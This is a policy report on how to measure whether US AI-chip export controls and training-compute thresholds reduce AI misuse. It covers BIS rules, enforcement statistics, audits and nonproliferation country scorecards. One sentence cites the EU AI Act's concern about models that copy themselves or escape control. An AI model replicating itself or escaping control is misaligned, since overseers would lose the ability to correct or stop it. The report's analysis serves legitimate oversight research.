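# Measuring whether compute and export-control rules reduce the misuse of AI

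## The rules, the misuse they target and the steps between them

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence through computing power. It covers the specialised chips that train and run AI models, the data centres that hold those chips, and the amount of calculation used to train a model. A licensing office may be able to track advanced chips because they are expensive physical objects that very few firms design or make. Trained models are harder to track because they are files that anyone who has them can copy in seconds. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China and some other countries. The European Union and California have attached legal duties to models trained with very large amounts of computation.

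Officials give preventing misuse as one reason for these rules. Misuse here means deliberately using an AI system to cause harm. It includes military uses that the controls are meant to prevent, but not unintended harm from an AI system.

It is hard to establish whether the rules reduce misuse, mostly because they act on chips and training runs, while the harm comes several steps later, often from someone who never bought a chip or trained a model. The US Commerce Department can count the licences it refused last year but not the weapons designs, break-ins or frauds that those refusals prevented, and it is unclear whether anyone could.

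### Controls on chips

An export control requires a government licence to send listed goods, software or technology to certain places or users, or for certain uses. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, issues the licences for AI chips. On 7 October 2022 BIS announced licence requirements for exports to China of advanced chips, computers containing them and the machines that make them. It defined a controlled chip partly by its calculation speed and partly by the speed of its connections to other chips. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, responded with the A800 and H800, which it could sell in China without a licence because their connections were slower.

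The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed that gap a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), in force from 17 November 2023. The rule introduced a simpler definition and extended the controls to more countries. It also covered companies by nationality as well as by location, so an exporter now needs a licence to ship a controlled chip anywhere in the world if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in "Country Group D:5", the states under a US arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 such states, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

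The simpler definition uses total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip works on. Multiplying by it puts different kinds of arithmetic on one scale, since a chip can usually do about twice as many operations per second on numbers half as long. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) gives the main cut-off as 4,800, less than a third of the H100's TPP, and a lower cut-off of 1,600 for chips with high performance relative to their area.

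That 2025 document, better known as the AI Diffusion Rule, was the most ambitious of the series. It would have required a licence for advanced chips to every destination in the world, with an exception for companies based in 18 partner countries and territories, and quotas for most of the rest. It also created a control on the weights, or trained parameters, of the most advanced models whose developers keep them private. BIS published the rule in January 2025 and gave companies until 15 May to comply. That May, under a new administration, it announced that it would not enforce the rule. The text remained in the regulations until November 2026, and this partial withdrawal caused confusion. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes guidance of 31 May 2026 in which BIS had to confirm that the 2023 requirement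 for foreign subsidiaries of Chinese firms still applied. A measure of US policy's strictness based on the number of rules adopted would have included the Diffusion Rule for twenty-two months.

Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security reviewed applications to sell such chips to China under a presumption of denial. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed this to case-by-case review for chips with a TPP under 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth. The new policy covers Nvidia's H200, which has the same TPP as the H100 and more memory. The seller must certify, among other things, that shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it ships to customers in the United States.

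The latest change concerns remote access, which means using controlled chips over a network, by renting them in a data centre abroad, without the chips crossing a border. For years the legal position was unclear at best. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised that selling computing capacity fell outside export rules because the provider ships nothing to the user. In October 2023, BIS asked the public how to handle cloud customers who train large models. It responded with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026.

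Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a company headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country access to more than 12 million TPP in total. The total counts linked data centres together, and a data centre that takes on such a customer after delivery also needs permission (National Law Review, 2026). The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops. It also requires a licence for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion (a controlled item reaching a user, place or use that its licence or the law does not allow). Buyers with US headquarters are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports.

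The limit of 12 million equals about 760 H100s, at 15,800 per chip. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch calculation of about 750.

The new rule complicates counting violations. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS also declared that the 2023 control had always covered chips bought on behalf of such companies, or chips in a data centre where one of them was the main remote user. It advised firms that had read the control more narrowly to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past deployments contestable. A rental contract signed in 2024 may therefore be lawful on one reading and an offence on the other, so the compliance record for those years depends on which reading is used.

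### Thresholds on training

The second family of rules applies to models, not chips. A training-compute threshold is the number of computing operations used in training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations), above which a model is subject to extra duties. Unlike TPP, which measures a chip's speed, FLOP in these laws measures the total computation used to train a model.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, though the provider may argue that its model does not. The provider must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission can fine providers from 2 August 2026.

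American rules have used a threshold ten times higher, 10^26, but its legal status has been less stable. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above it to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The Diffusion Rule's control on model weights used the same threshold, and BIS removed that control along with the rest of the rule in November 2026, the National Law Review reports. The threshold remains in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The act requires developers of models above 10^26 to publish information about them and report critical safety incidents, and it places further duties on the largest companies.

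A rough calculation connects the two families. Twelve million TPP, divided by 16 bits, is 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10^17. A company that rented that much and achieved 40 per cent of the theoretical speed, a reasonable assumption for a large training run, would perform about 9.5 × 10^24 operations in a year. So a Chinese company just under the new rental limit could train a model at about the European threshold in a year, but would need more than ten years to reach the American one. This calculation covers only scale, and whether either threshold identifies the dangerous models is disputed.

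### What the rules are for

To judge whether a rule worked, an evaluator has to know what its authors wanted from it. The official texts give several answers.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that its 2022 controls restricted exports that would "advance China's military modernization and surveillance efforts", and it named weapons of mass destruction among its concerns. It added that it had sought "not to undercut U.S. technology leadership". In the January 2025 Diffusion Rule, BIS expanded its list of concerns. It cited an intelligence assessment that AI could "lower the barriers to entry for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction" and support powerful cyber operations, and it wanted to keep advanced models from "malicious state and non-state actors". A year later, when it made H200 sales possible, BIS cited the need "to maintain the United States' technological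 superiority". In the remote-access rule, BIS again focuses on foreign military and intelligence activity, and its examples of the threat are more effective weapons, cyber-espionage, the theft of algorithms and "weaponized disinformation".

These passages combine at least three aims: denying AI to rival armed forces, keeping a technological lead, and preventing chemical, biological and cyber misuse by anyone. Only the first and third are about misuse. The second is separate because criminals can use the leading country's models every day, and a country can lose its lead without any increase in attacks. Evidence that Chinese companies fell a year behind would be relevant to the second aim but might be of little use in judging the third.

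The aims also conflict. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that exporting "even small quantities" of advanced chips to destinations of concern posed significant risks, because military and intelligence services could use them. In January 2026 it was ready to consider sales of a chip at more than three times the control threshold, in volumes up to half of the American market for that product. One can defend the change, since the sales come with conditions and the US may gain from Chinese reliance on American hardware. But only two of the six certifications in the preamble to the 2026 rule concern who will use the chips: the sale must not breach the existing bans on military and other prohibited users, and the buyer must screen its remote customers. The other four cover technical specifications, independent testing, supply to American customers and the 50 per cent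 cap. BIS estimated that the change would bring 100 more licence applications a year and 28.3 extra hours of paperwork. It exempted the rule from a deregulation order because it said the main direct benefit was to national security, but it did not quantify that benefit.

Threshold laws have similarly mixed aims. The preamble to the EU's AI Act mentions chemical and biological weapons and offensive cyber capabilities, but also models that copy themselves or escape control, a harm that requires no human misuse. Reducing misuse is therefore only part of the European threshold's purpose.

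The chip controls are best suited to misuse by a state's armed forces, intelligence services and security services. These bodies have budgets and can order large clusters themselves or through national companies. They also have a known location, so a rule based on where a company is headquartered can reach them to some extent. The rule targets them only loosely, though. Apart from the exemption for recommender systems, it treats a Chinese retailer and a Chinese arms laboratory alike, because BIS cannot easily tell which civilian computing will end up in military hands.

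Criminals, by contrast, have little reason to buy a cluster when they can open an account with a commercial AI service or download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can run on their own hardware. A fraud ring or ransomware gang wants money, acts often, and can work from any country, including the United States. Terrorists and lone actors can use the same routes, but their attempts are rare and a single success could do enormous harm. That rarity matters for evaluation because a monthly count of fraud can rise or fall, while a count of AI-assisted biological attacks may stay at zero for decades with or without the rule.

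The Diffusion Rule shows that a chip control may fit these last two groups poorly. The Bureau of Industry and Security named non-state actors among its reasons for the rule, but it required no licence for the weights of open-weight models and placed no new restrictions on access through applications and programming interfaces. It argued that keeping the most advanced weights and the largest clusters in secure places for a while would give developers time to understand each generation of models and build in protections before it spread. The argument is coherent, but it makes the reduction in crime or terrorism depend on what developers do with that time, which an export licence does not govern.

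### From rule to harm

The sequence from a rule to its intended effect has six steps: rule, compliance, access to compute, capability, attempted misuse, and harm. The sequence works differently for the two families of rules.

| Step | Chip controls | Training-compute thresholds | What an evaluator might count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Licence for listed chips | Duties above 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP | Rules adopted |
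| Compliance | Exporters apply for licences and screen buyers | Developers notify, test and report | Licences, inspections, fines |
| Access to compute | Restricted users get fewer or weaker chips | No restriction | Chips shipped, smuggled or rented |
| Capability | Restricted users build weaker models and weapons | Models give less help to misusers | Test results of models |
| Attempted misuse | Armies do less with AI | Criminals and lone actors try less, or fail earlier | Recorded cases |
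| Harm | Less military damage | Fewer victims and losses | Deaths, injuries, money lost |

An activity measure is a count of what an agency does, such as licences decided, checks made or fines imposed, and belongs at the top of the table. The outcome is the change a rule is meant to bring about, here less misuse or less harmful misuse, and belongs at the bottom. Most of what researchers can observe lies in between and serves as a proxy metric, a quantity they measure because the one that matters is harder to observe. For example, the number of advanced chips in Chinese data centres is a proxy for what the Chinese military can do with AI. How good a proxy it is depends on the steps below it, which usually have the least data.

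Each step can fail even when the one before it succeeds. Exporters may obey every rule while their former customers rent the same chips abroad. A company short of chips may train more efficiently or start from somebody else's open-weight model. An army limited to an older model may find it good enough. An example with invented numbers shows how much of a control's effect can be lost between steps. Suppose a control cuts legal chip sales to a country by 80 per cent, and buyers replace three quarters of the missing chips through smuggling and rental. Access then falls by 20 per cent. If engineers make up half of that through better software, the loss in effective computing power is about 10 per cent, although an annual report could accurately say that legal sales fell by 80 per cent. Nobody knows how a 10 per cent loss of computing power would affect the number of cyberattacks.

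The table also leaves out the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the rule. The year before the rule is a poor substitute because the field grows so fast. If Chinese companies had twice as much computing power in 2026 as in 2024, the control might have failed completely, or it might have prevented a fivefold increase. A fall in misuse could also be wrongly credited to the rule if it happened because banks improved their fraud checks or AI companies closed more accounts. The repeated changes in US policy may help a little, because each one is a possible natural experiment.

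Proxies can also become less reliable once governments act on them. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down when policymakers use it for control. Goodhart's law, in its popular form, holds that a measure used as a target stops measuring well. For example, shipments of advanced chips to China were a fair guide to how much computing power Chinese firms had before the United States restricted them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that imports then rose in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, where data centres supplied computing power to Chinese customers over the network. Shipments to China therefore became a much worse guide to the computing power that Chinese firms could use.

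## Licence, inspection and penalty statistics, and what audits found behind them

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, provides the most regular evidence on them. Congress requires it to report every year on a list of subjects, beginning with the controls' effect on threats to national security. BIS addressed that subject in one sentence of its *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025), writing that the controls had a positive impact by ensuring that sensitive items "were not diverted to parties of concern". It gave no measurement to support this. Later in the report, it described an indictment over an alleged scheme to send $2.5 billion of servers to China through South-East Asia.

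The remaining statistics mostly measure activity. BIS reports some by fiscal year and others by calendar year, so they do not all cover the same twelve months, and it does not separate AI chips from other goods in any of them.

| Measure | Period | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Licence applications processed | Calendar 2025 | About 30,500 |
| Additions to the Entity List | 2025 | 142 |
| End-use checks | Fiscal 2025 | 1,840, in 73 countries |
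| Warning letters, detentions and seizures of goods | Fiscal 2025 | 455, 705 and 232 |
| Criminal convictions | Fiscal 2025 | 65 |
| Administrative enforcement actions | Fiscal 2025 | 53 |
| Civil penalties | Fiscal 2025 | $108.1 million |
| Criminal fines, forfeitures and restitution | Fiscal 2025 | $170.8 million |

### Licences, listings and inspections

BIS took an average of 62 days to process a licence application in 2025, against 60 in 2024. It did not report how many of the year's 30,500 applications it approved, refused or sent back. The average covers only completed cases, so it can stay steady while a backlog of difficult applications grows. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026), a law firm's survey, describes licensing as slower amid staff turnover and a long government shutdown. In fiscal 2023 there were 37,943 applications,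 according to *Export Controls* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office. The drop of about a fifth since then could mean that exporters gave up applying, that BIS worked more slowly, or that companies redesigned their products to avoid needing a licence.

The Entity List is equally hard to interpret. It names foreign companies and people who need extra licences to receive American goods. BIS added 465 of them in fiscal 2023, by GAO's count, and 142 in 2025. This drop alone does not show that BIS relaxed its controls, because the number of restricted firms also depended on how BIS treated affiliates. In September 2025 it extended the restrictions to affiliates of certain listed companies, so that one listing could cover much of a corporate group. It then paused that rule, as Miller & Chevalier note.

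The number of licences granted for companies already on the list is more informative. BIS says the Biden administration granted over 2,100, mostly for the chipmaker SMIC and the electronics company Huawei, while BIS granted 16 between April and December 2025. Allowing for the shorter period, that is a fall of about 96 per cent. These figures don't show how much trade the fall stopped, because BIS gave neither the number of applications nor the value of the goods.

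An end-use check is an inspection to confirm that an exported item is where, and with whom, the exporter said it would be. In fiscal 2025 BIS made 54 checks before shipment and 1,786 afterwards. It published these counts but not the results. *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, gives some of the missing information. BIS officials told the staff that a check is "favorable" if inspectors detect no violation and "unfavorable" if they find one or catch the company giving false information. It is "unverified" if they cannot tell, perhaps because they cannot find the company. On average about a quarter of checks are unfavourable or unverified. At that rate, about 460 of the fiscal 2025 checks would have been one or the other. The State Department, which licenses weapons exports, does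 publish the results of its own checks. Fewer than a third of the cases it closed in fiscal 2025 were unfavourable, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*.

BIS chooses which buyers to inspect, so a quarter is not a reliable estimate of the rate of diversion. If inspectors mostly visit doubtful buyers, the share of bad results will be higher than among buyers in general. A favourable result can also be wrong, since smugglers have staged sham inspections. A random sample would remove at least the selection problem. If inspectors visited 400 randomly chosen buyers of controlled chips and found that 20 no longer had them, the best estimate of diversion would be 5 per cent, give or take about two percentage points.

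The location of checks also matters, and a global total doesn't show it. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that in 2024 BIS had 11 export control officers abroad, posted in nine countries and each covering the surrounding region. Countries outside those regions got a visit every two or three years from a pair of agents, who typically completed 25 to 30 checks in a week. In fiscal 2022 and 2023, BIS made 1,304 checks aimed at diversion to Russia. Five were in Armenia and none were in Georgia, although four large American chipmakers had nearly doubled their combined exports to those two countries between 2021 and 2022. By 2023, exports to Armenia were almost 12 times the 2021 level.

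BIS has grown since. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, his July testimony to Congress as head of the bureau, Kessler (2026) said BIS had 25 enforcement officials stationed overseas and asked for money to raise that to 65. He wanted the whole enforcement unit to grow from 299 positions to 669.

### What the penalties were for

The civil and criminal sums for fiscal 2025 add up to $278.8 million. David Peters, BIS's assistant secretary for export enforcement, used them to argue that his unit pays for itself. In *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (Peters, 2026), he told a House subcommittee on 24 February that the unit had received $87 million that year and generated $192 million in penalties, more than $81 million in forfeitures and $5 million in restitution. That is about $3.20 for every dollar. The Senate investigators' figure of $191 million covers the whole bureau's budget, including licensing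 staff, and would lower the return to about $1.50. Both ratios measure revenue, so they would fall to zero if every exporter obeyed the law, and the unit would appear to be a waste of money.

Two cases made up 89 per cent of the total. Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip-design tools, incurred $173.8 million in civil and criminal penalties. It had supplied a Chinese defence university under an alias, and BIS links those exports to the modernisation of China's nuclear weapons. This is the closest the annual report comes to describing the kind of misuse the controls are meant to prevent, though the penalty came after the exports. Hansen Helicopters and a co-defendant incurred $75.3 million for offences that included aircraft fraud and employing uncertified mechanics. That case has no obvious connection with such misuse, but BIS includes it in the same total. BIS suspended half of Cadence's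 civil penalty until the company paid its criminal fine, so the sums imposed may exceed the sums paid.

BIS lists 63 convictions by name. Of these, 28 concern firearms or their parts, many bound for Mexico or the Dominican Republic, and one concerns unregistered pesticides. Two involve equipment for making or designing chips, but BIS describes none of the 63 as a case about AI chips. Only ten of the 53 administrative actions carried a fine. Twenty-nine took export privileges away from people already convicted in court, mostly of smuggling guns or ammunition, and 13 were temporary orders, mostly against Russian airlines. Ural Airlines appears twice because BIS renewed its order in October 2024 and September 2025.

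BIS relies on growth in penalties as its main evidence of tougher enforcement. Kessler told Congress that they had increased "more than 18-fold", from $16 million in calendar 2024 to $324 million in 2025. Without the Cadence and helicopter cases, the 2025 figure would be about $75 million, still nearly five times the 2024 figure. But 2024 was a low starting point. In January 2024, a senior BIS official said that much larger fines were coming soon, but the Senate investigators noted that December that none had come. Some of the cases BIS closed in 2025 were probably already under way by then.

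### Violations and the share that BIS detects

Even a consistent count of AI-chip cases would leave a deeper problem. The detection rate is the share of all violations that someone discovers and records. Recorded violations therefore equal true violations multiplied by the detection rate:

recorded violations = true violations × detection rate

Two countries could each record 50 cases a year even if one had ten times as much smuggling as the other. This would happen if the first detected 5 per cent of 1,000 violations and the second detected 50 per cent of 100.

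Changes over time are ambiguous in the same way. If a larger budget doubles the detection rate from 5 to 10 per cent while violations fall from 1,000 to 600, recorded cases still rise from 50 to 60. Actual indictments rose from 112 in 2024 to 162 in 2025, which would mean that violations rose by 45 per cent if the detection rate was constant, but fell by 28 per cent if it doubled. BIS publishes no estimate of the detection rate, so readers cannot tell whether violations rose or fell.

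Staff shortages make the count even less informative. Kessler said his officials had more cases and leads than they could handle. An office that can complete only 50 cases a year will record about 50 whether there are 200 violations or 2,000, so the total depends mainly on the number of investigators. Detection may also depend on outsiders. According to Citizen Portal's summary of the February hearing, the opening speaker said the government learned of at least one case from a technology blog.

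The detection rate affects deterrence too. Peters explained that the maximum civil fine is twice the value of the unlawful transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher. A $10 million sale could therefore bring a fine of up to $20 million. If the seller has a 50 per cent chance of being caught, the expected fine at that maximum is $10 million, the whole value of the sale. At 5 per cent it is $1 million, which a smuggler could cover with a reasonable profit margin. Peters asked Congress for higher limits, but doubling the detection rate would raise the expected fine as much as doubling the maximum. The calculation leaves out prison, the loss of export privileges and damage to reputation, any of which may worry a large company more than the fine.

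Penalties also come years after the conduct they punish. In February 2026 Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, agreed to pay about $252 million over shipments in 2021 and 2022 to a company on the Entity List. Peters called it the legal maximum, which implies goods worth about $126 million. Annual penalty statistics would record the case four or five years after the shipments. Most of the shipping period came before the first AI-chip controls of October 2022, so the fine is poor evidence of how exporters responded to those controls. If the fine makes exporters more careful now, the effect on cases of this kind may not show up in the statistics until about 2030.

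The Applied Materials settlement is also more than twice the total civil penalties for fiscal 2025. Kessler said in July 2026 that BIS had already doubled the previous year's administrative penalties, and this settlement alone was enough to do that.

### What stays secret

Outsiders cannot correct for most of these problems because they cannot see the files. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 keeps licence applications, BIS's decisions on them and evidence from investigations confidential unless the Secretary of Commerce finds that releasing them would be in the national interest.

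There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. A licence application identifies the buyer and describes the product, so a competitor could learn a great deal from it. Publishing the result of an inspection could warn a smuggler that investigators had noticed him. During the Senate inquiry, BIS officials also worried that requests for certain records of their dealings with chip companies would discourage voluntary cooperation. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations objected that the regulator was in effect asking Congress for less scrutiny of the firms it regulates. Protecting trade secrets and investigations does not seem to require withholding aggregate figures, such as the number of AI-chip licences refused each year or the share of inspections that found the goods missing.

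A bill introduced by Representative Ronny Jackson, which became law on 19 August 2025, requires an annual report to two congressional committees on licence applications, other authorisations and end-use checks. According to Congress.wiki's summary, the report must give details of each application, the results of the checks and overall statistics, while protecting confidential information and investigations. The law set a deadline of one year for the first report, but the text in *United States Code · Title 50* makes the duty "subject to the availability of appropriations".

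The law sends the new reports to congressional committees and does not require their publication, so they will help Congress more than anyone else. According to Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* (2025), they cover only parties on the Entity List and the Military End User List. They would not include an application to sell H200 chips to a Chinese company on neither list, or a check on an unlisted data centre in Malaysia.

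The law may also change the figures it requires BIS to report. A lawyer quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Exporters Should Weigh Impact of New BIS Licensing Transparency Law* (2025) expects BIS to make more checks, bring more enforcement cases and take longer over the applications it must report. If he is right, Congress's reporting requirement may explain part of any rise in checks after 2025.

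### The audits

Auditors can see files that the public cannot, so they could in principle judge whether the controls work. In January 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, a Republican, and Margaret Hassan, a Democrat, asked GAO to study how effective the 2022 and 2023 rules had been in preventing China from acquiring certain advanced chips or developing the capacity to make them (U.S. Senate, 2024).

That question was already about access and capability rather than misuse, and the letter then narrowed it to five topics: BIS's progress in implementing the rules, cooperation between US agencies, allies' cooperation against diversion, the allies' own controls, and companies' difficulties with compliance. An auditor could cover all five thoroughly without estimating how many chips had reached China.

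GAO answered that December with *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, which describes how BIS wrote the rules and which agencies helped. The auditors analysed 145 public comments and interviewed four chip companies, an outside lawyer and two industry associations. From these they identified ten kinds of compliance problem, such as unclear definitions and lost business, and six kinds of step BIS had taken in response. In the methods section, they wrote, "We did not assess effectiveness of the rules in achieving their objectives."

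The report is still useful on compliance. Companies told GAO that they had hired lawyers, screened customers more closely and dropped some buyers altogether. BIS officials said that industry was generally complying, and pointed to the licence applications it was submitting. But companies that smuggle chips don't apply for licences, so the applications are evidence of compliance only among law-abiding firms. GAO's web page for the report, *Export Controls* (2024), says the request covered development, implementation and compliance, and does not mention effectiveness. GAO and the senators may have agreed on a more manageable scope. GAO also promised two further reports, one on enforcement and foreign partners and the other on BIS's processes and resources.

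In its June 2025 report on resources, GAO found that BIS's funding had roughly doubled between fiscal 2013 and 2024, an increase of 52 per cent after inflation. But more than half of the new positions went to an office that protects American communications and technology supply chains, which is separate from export-control work. The licensing side had 217 positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024, while annual applications rose by 53 per cent over the decade to 2023. Enforcement grew from 171 positions to 247. BIS had no long-term staffing plan. It had last prepared one in 2016 and stopped mentioning it in budget requests after fiscal 2017. BIS officials said that unpredictable funding discouraged them from planning more than a year ahead.

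The Departments of Defense, Energy and State review many licence applications, but GAO found that BIS kept some of its background reports on foreign buyers on a classified website that only a few of their staff could open. Officials at these departments said they had sometimes recommended refusing a licence only to trigger the dispute procedure, in which BIS would have to share more information. A researcher who used recommended refusals to measure how dangerous the applications were would therefore include some that were made only to get information.

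Defense officials also said that BIS had removed agreed conditions from seven licences without consulting them. BIS acknowledged doing so in five cases and said that the conditions were redundant or did not apply to the transaction. It said it had agreed in 2023 to send such disagreements back for discussion. The Commerce Department accepted all four of GAO's recommendations, which covered staff planning, access to information, consultation and clearer guidance.

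The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations was much harsher. Its staff examined BIS's computer systems, which date from 2006, and found that officers could search for only one company at a time. In some fields a misplaced full stop could hide a match. To assemble a complete set of records, several analysts ran overlapping searches and merged the results by hand. Officers also had no way to mark a licence case as related to the Russian sanctions. If BIS cannot easily label its cases by subject, it will struggle to count them that way, even for its own use. BIS estimated that modernising the systems would cost $100 million.

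The investigators also criticised BIS's dealings with companies. BIS publishes guidance on what a good compliance programme contains but does not require any of it, and it reviews a company's programme only when the company asks. Between fiscal 2022 and May 2024 it reviewed four in the semiconductor industry. None belonged to AMD, Analog Devices, Intel or Texas Instruments, whose chips researchers had repeatedly found in Russian weapons. BIS replied that voluntary cooperation works better than regulation because companies differ and can adapt quickly to informal requests. It said that it would make many more inspections if it could hire more officers abroad, and that larger fines were coming, as they did in 2025 and 2026. But because BIS reviewed so few programmes, it had little direct knowledge of whether firms' internal checks worked. If firms reported few violations of their own, that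 could mean either that they complied well or that they checked themselves poorly.

Unlike GAO, the subcommittee judged whether the controls worked, and it found them ineffective against Russia. It cited research by the KSE Institute in Kyiv showing that Russian imports of battlefield goods had largely returned to pre-war levels by the end of 2023. Import figures are better evidence than a count of licences because they measure what Russia obtained. They do not establish what Russia would have imported without the controls, and a country at war would presumably have wanted far more than before. The investigators also had physical evidence that an auditor of the AI-chip rules would lack. Researchers in Ukraine can take a missile apart and read the maker's name on its components, but an AI chip that helped to design a missile stays in a data centre and leaves no mark on the weapon.

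## Country scorecards in nonproliferation regimes

BIS's statistics cover one country's enforcement, but diverted goods usually pass through several countries. Governments and researchers have therefore tried to score countries on how well they control dangerous trade. The most complete attempts concern nonproliferation, the effort to stop nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from spreading. Anyone ranking countries on AI chip controls will probably start from these scorecards.

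### Resolution 1540 and its matrix

The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 in April 2004, after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the discovery of A. Q. Khan's nuclear smuggling network in Pakistan. It legally requires every UN member to outlaw attempts by terrorists and other non-state groups to acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to account for and guard related materials, to control its exports and borders, and to report these steps to a committee of the Council.

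The committee enters information from these reports in a matrix, which has a row for each obligation and separate cells for the law and its enforcement. An X means that a measure exists, and a question mark means that this is unresolved. Many cells were empty at first because many states sent nothing. When the committee's first mandate ended in April 2006, 62 states had not reported, and only seven more did so between May 2006 and August 2007 (Weiner, Braun and colleagues, 2007, *Enhancing Implementation of U.N. Security Council Resolution 1540*). A missing report is hard to score because the state may have weak controls, or it may be small, with few officials and nothing worth stealing.

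Weiner and colleagues at Stanford University thought the matrix had been reasonably effective as a catalogue of laws but gave little basis for judging how those laws operated in practice. They advised the committee to ask about implementation and drafted a long list of questions. These included how many licences a state had refused for every one it approved, and whether it had refused any because of proliferation risks rather than faulty paperwork. They also covered how many exporters the state had investigated and prosecuted, how many deliveries it had inspected abroad in the past two years, and whether its customs officers had ever seized a shipment over weapons concerns.

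The answers would measure activity and have the same weakness as BIS's figures. Still, they would distinguish a country that uses its export law from one that passed the law but hired nobody to apply it. Honest answers would be hard to get. Weiner and colleagues expected some governments to be reluctant, and the first collection method they listed was more self-reporting.

They worried about "reporting fatigue" and proposed fitting the questions to each country's exposure: the weapons-related materials it holds, the goods and people crossing its borders, and the terrorist groups active there. A country with almost no relevant industry would skip most of the questions. They also doubted that export controls were the right thing to examine for nuclear terrorism, because a group that already had enough uranium or plutonium could buy most of the remaining equipment commercially. Even a state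 with an excellent export law could therefore leave the main route to a terrorist bomb open, so they gave priority to guarding those materials in the 40 or so countries that held them.

The Security Council has since moved in the same direction, calling in its follow-up resolutions of 2016 and 2022 for more attention to enforcement and to the financing of proliferation. Albright, Burkhard and colleagues (2024), in *The Peddling Peril Index (PPI) 2023/2024*, consider these resolutions "under-implemented" and point out that no body has a mandate to evaluate how well national trade controls work worldwide.

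### How the Peddling Peril Index adds up

The Peddling Peril Index ranks 200 countries, territories and other entities on their controls over strategic goods, mainly nuclear ones. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research organisation in Washington, publishes it every two years. The 2023/2024 edition uses 104 indicators in five weighted groups. Of the indicators, 88 add points, nine subtract them, five give extra credit and two are rounds of expert judgement.

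| Group | Maximum points | Share earned by all countries together |
|---|---|---|
| International commitment | 100 | 58% |
| Legislation | 200 | 63% |
| Ability to monitor and detect trade | 200 | 54% |
| Ability to prevent proliferation financing | 400 | 30% |
| Adequacy of enforcement | 400 | 42% |
| Total | 1,300 | 45% |

The mean score was 579, up from 546 in the previous edition. France came first with 1,083 points, and the lowest score was minus 188.

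Most indicators are worth 5, 10 or 15 raw points, and the institute rescales each group's raw total to the maximum in the table:

group score = (raw points earned ÷ raw points possible) × group maximum

Enforcement has 215 possible raw points, which are scaled to 400, so a 10-point indicator adds 10 ÷ 215 × 400, or about 19 points, to the final score. A 10-point indicator in international commitment adds only about four, because that category's 230 raw points are scaled to 100.

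The institute's staff and advisers set these weights by judgement, and the weights affect the ranking. Suppose country A earns 90 per cent for legislation and 30 per cent for enforcement, while country B earns 50 and 60 per cent. With equal weights, A leads 60 to 55. If enforcement counts double, as it does in the index, B leads 57 to 50. Giving enforcement more weight seems right for an index of how controls work, but only if the indicators in the enforcement group measure enforcement.

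None of the group's 23 indicators that earn points counts prosecutions for export offences, seizures or inspections of exported goods. The indicators worth the most points include having a legal basis for policing goods in transit, which the institute scores largely from the 1540 matrix, and taking part in foreign training programmes. A country also earns points for belonging to Interpol, as nearly every country does, for having an identifiable border guard, and for posting its list of controlled goods where a staff member can find it in about ten minutes. The institute wanted to know whether companies could report their own export violations to the authorities, but it found no systematic data, so it checked whether they could report their own tax violations instead.

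Some of the difference between countries in the matrix comes from how thoroughly their diplomats fill in forms. Albright and colleagues found that about 17 fewer countries had reported on enforcing their transshipment laws than on enforcing their transit laws, even though many cited the same law for both. The institute's staff corrected for this where they could by looking up the laws themselves.

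Actual violations count mostly as deductions. China lost 35 raw points for breaches of UN sanctions on North Korea, the most of any country. A country also loses 10 raw points if any company or person there appears on certain American or European blacklists, including the BIS Entity List. So if BIS lists a company from a country with a clean record, that country's final score falls by about 19 points, even though its own controls haven't changed.

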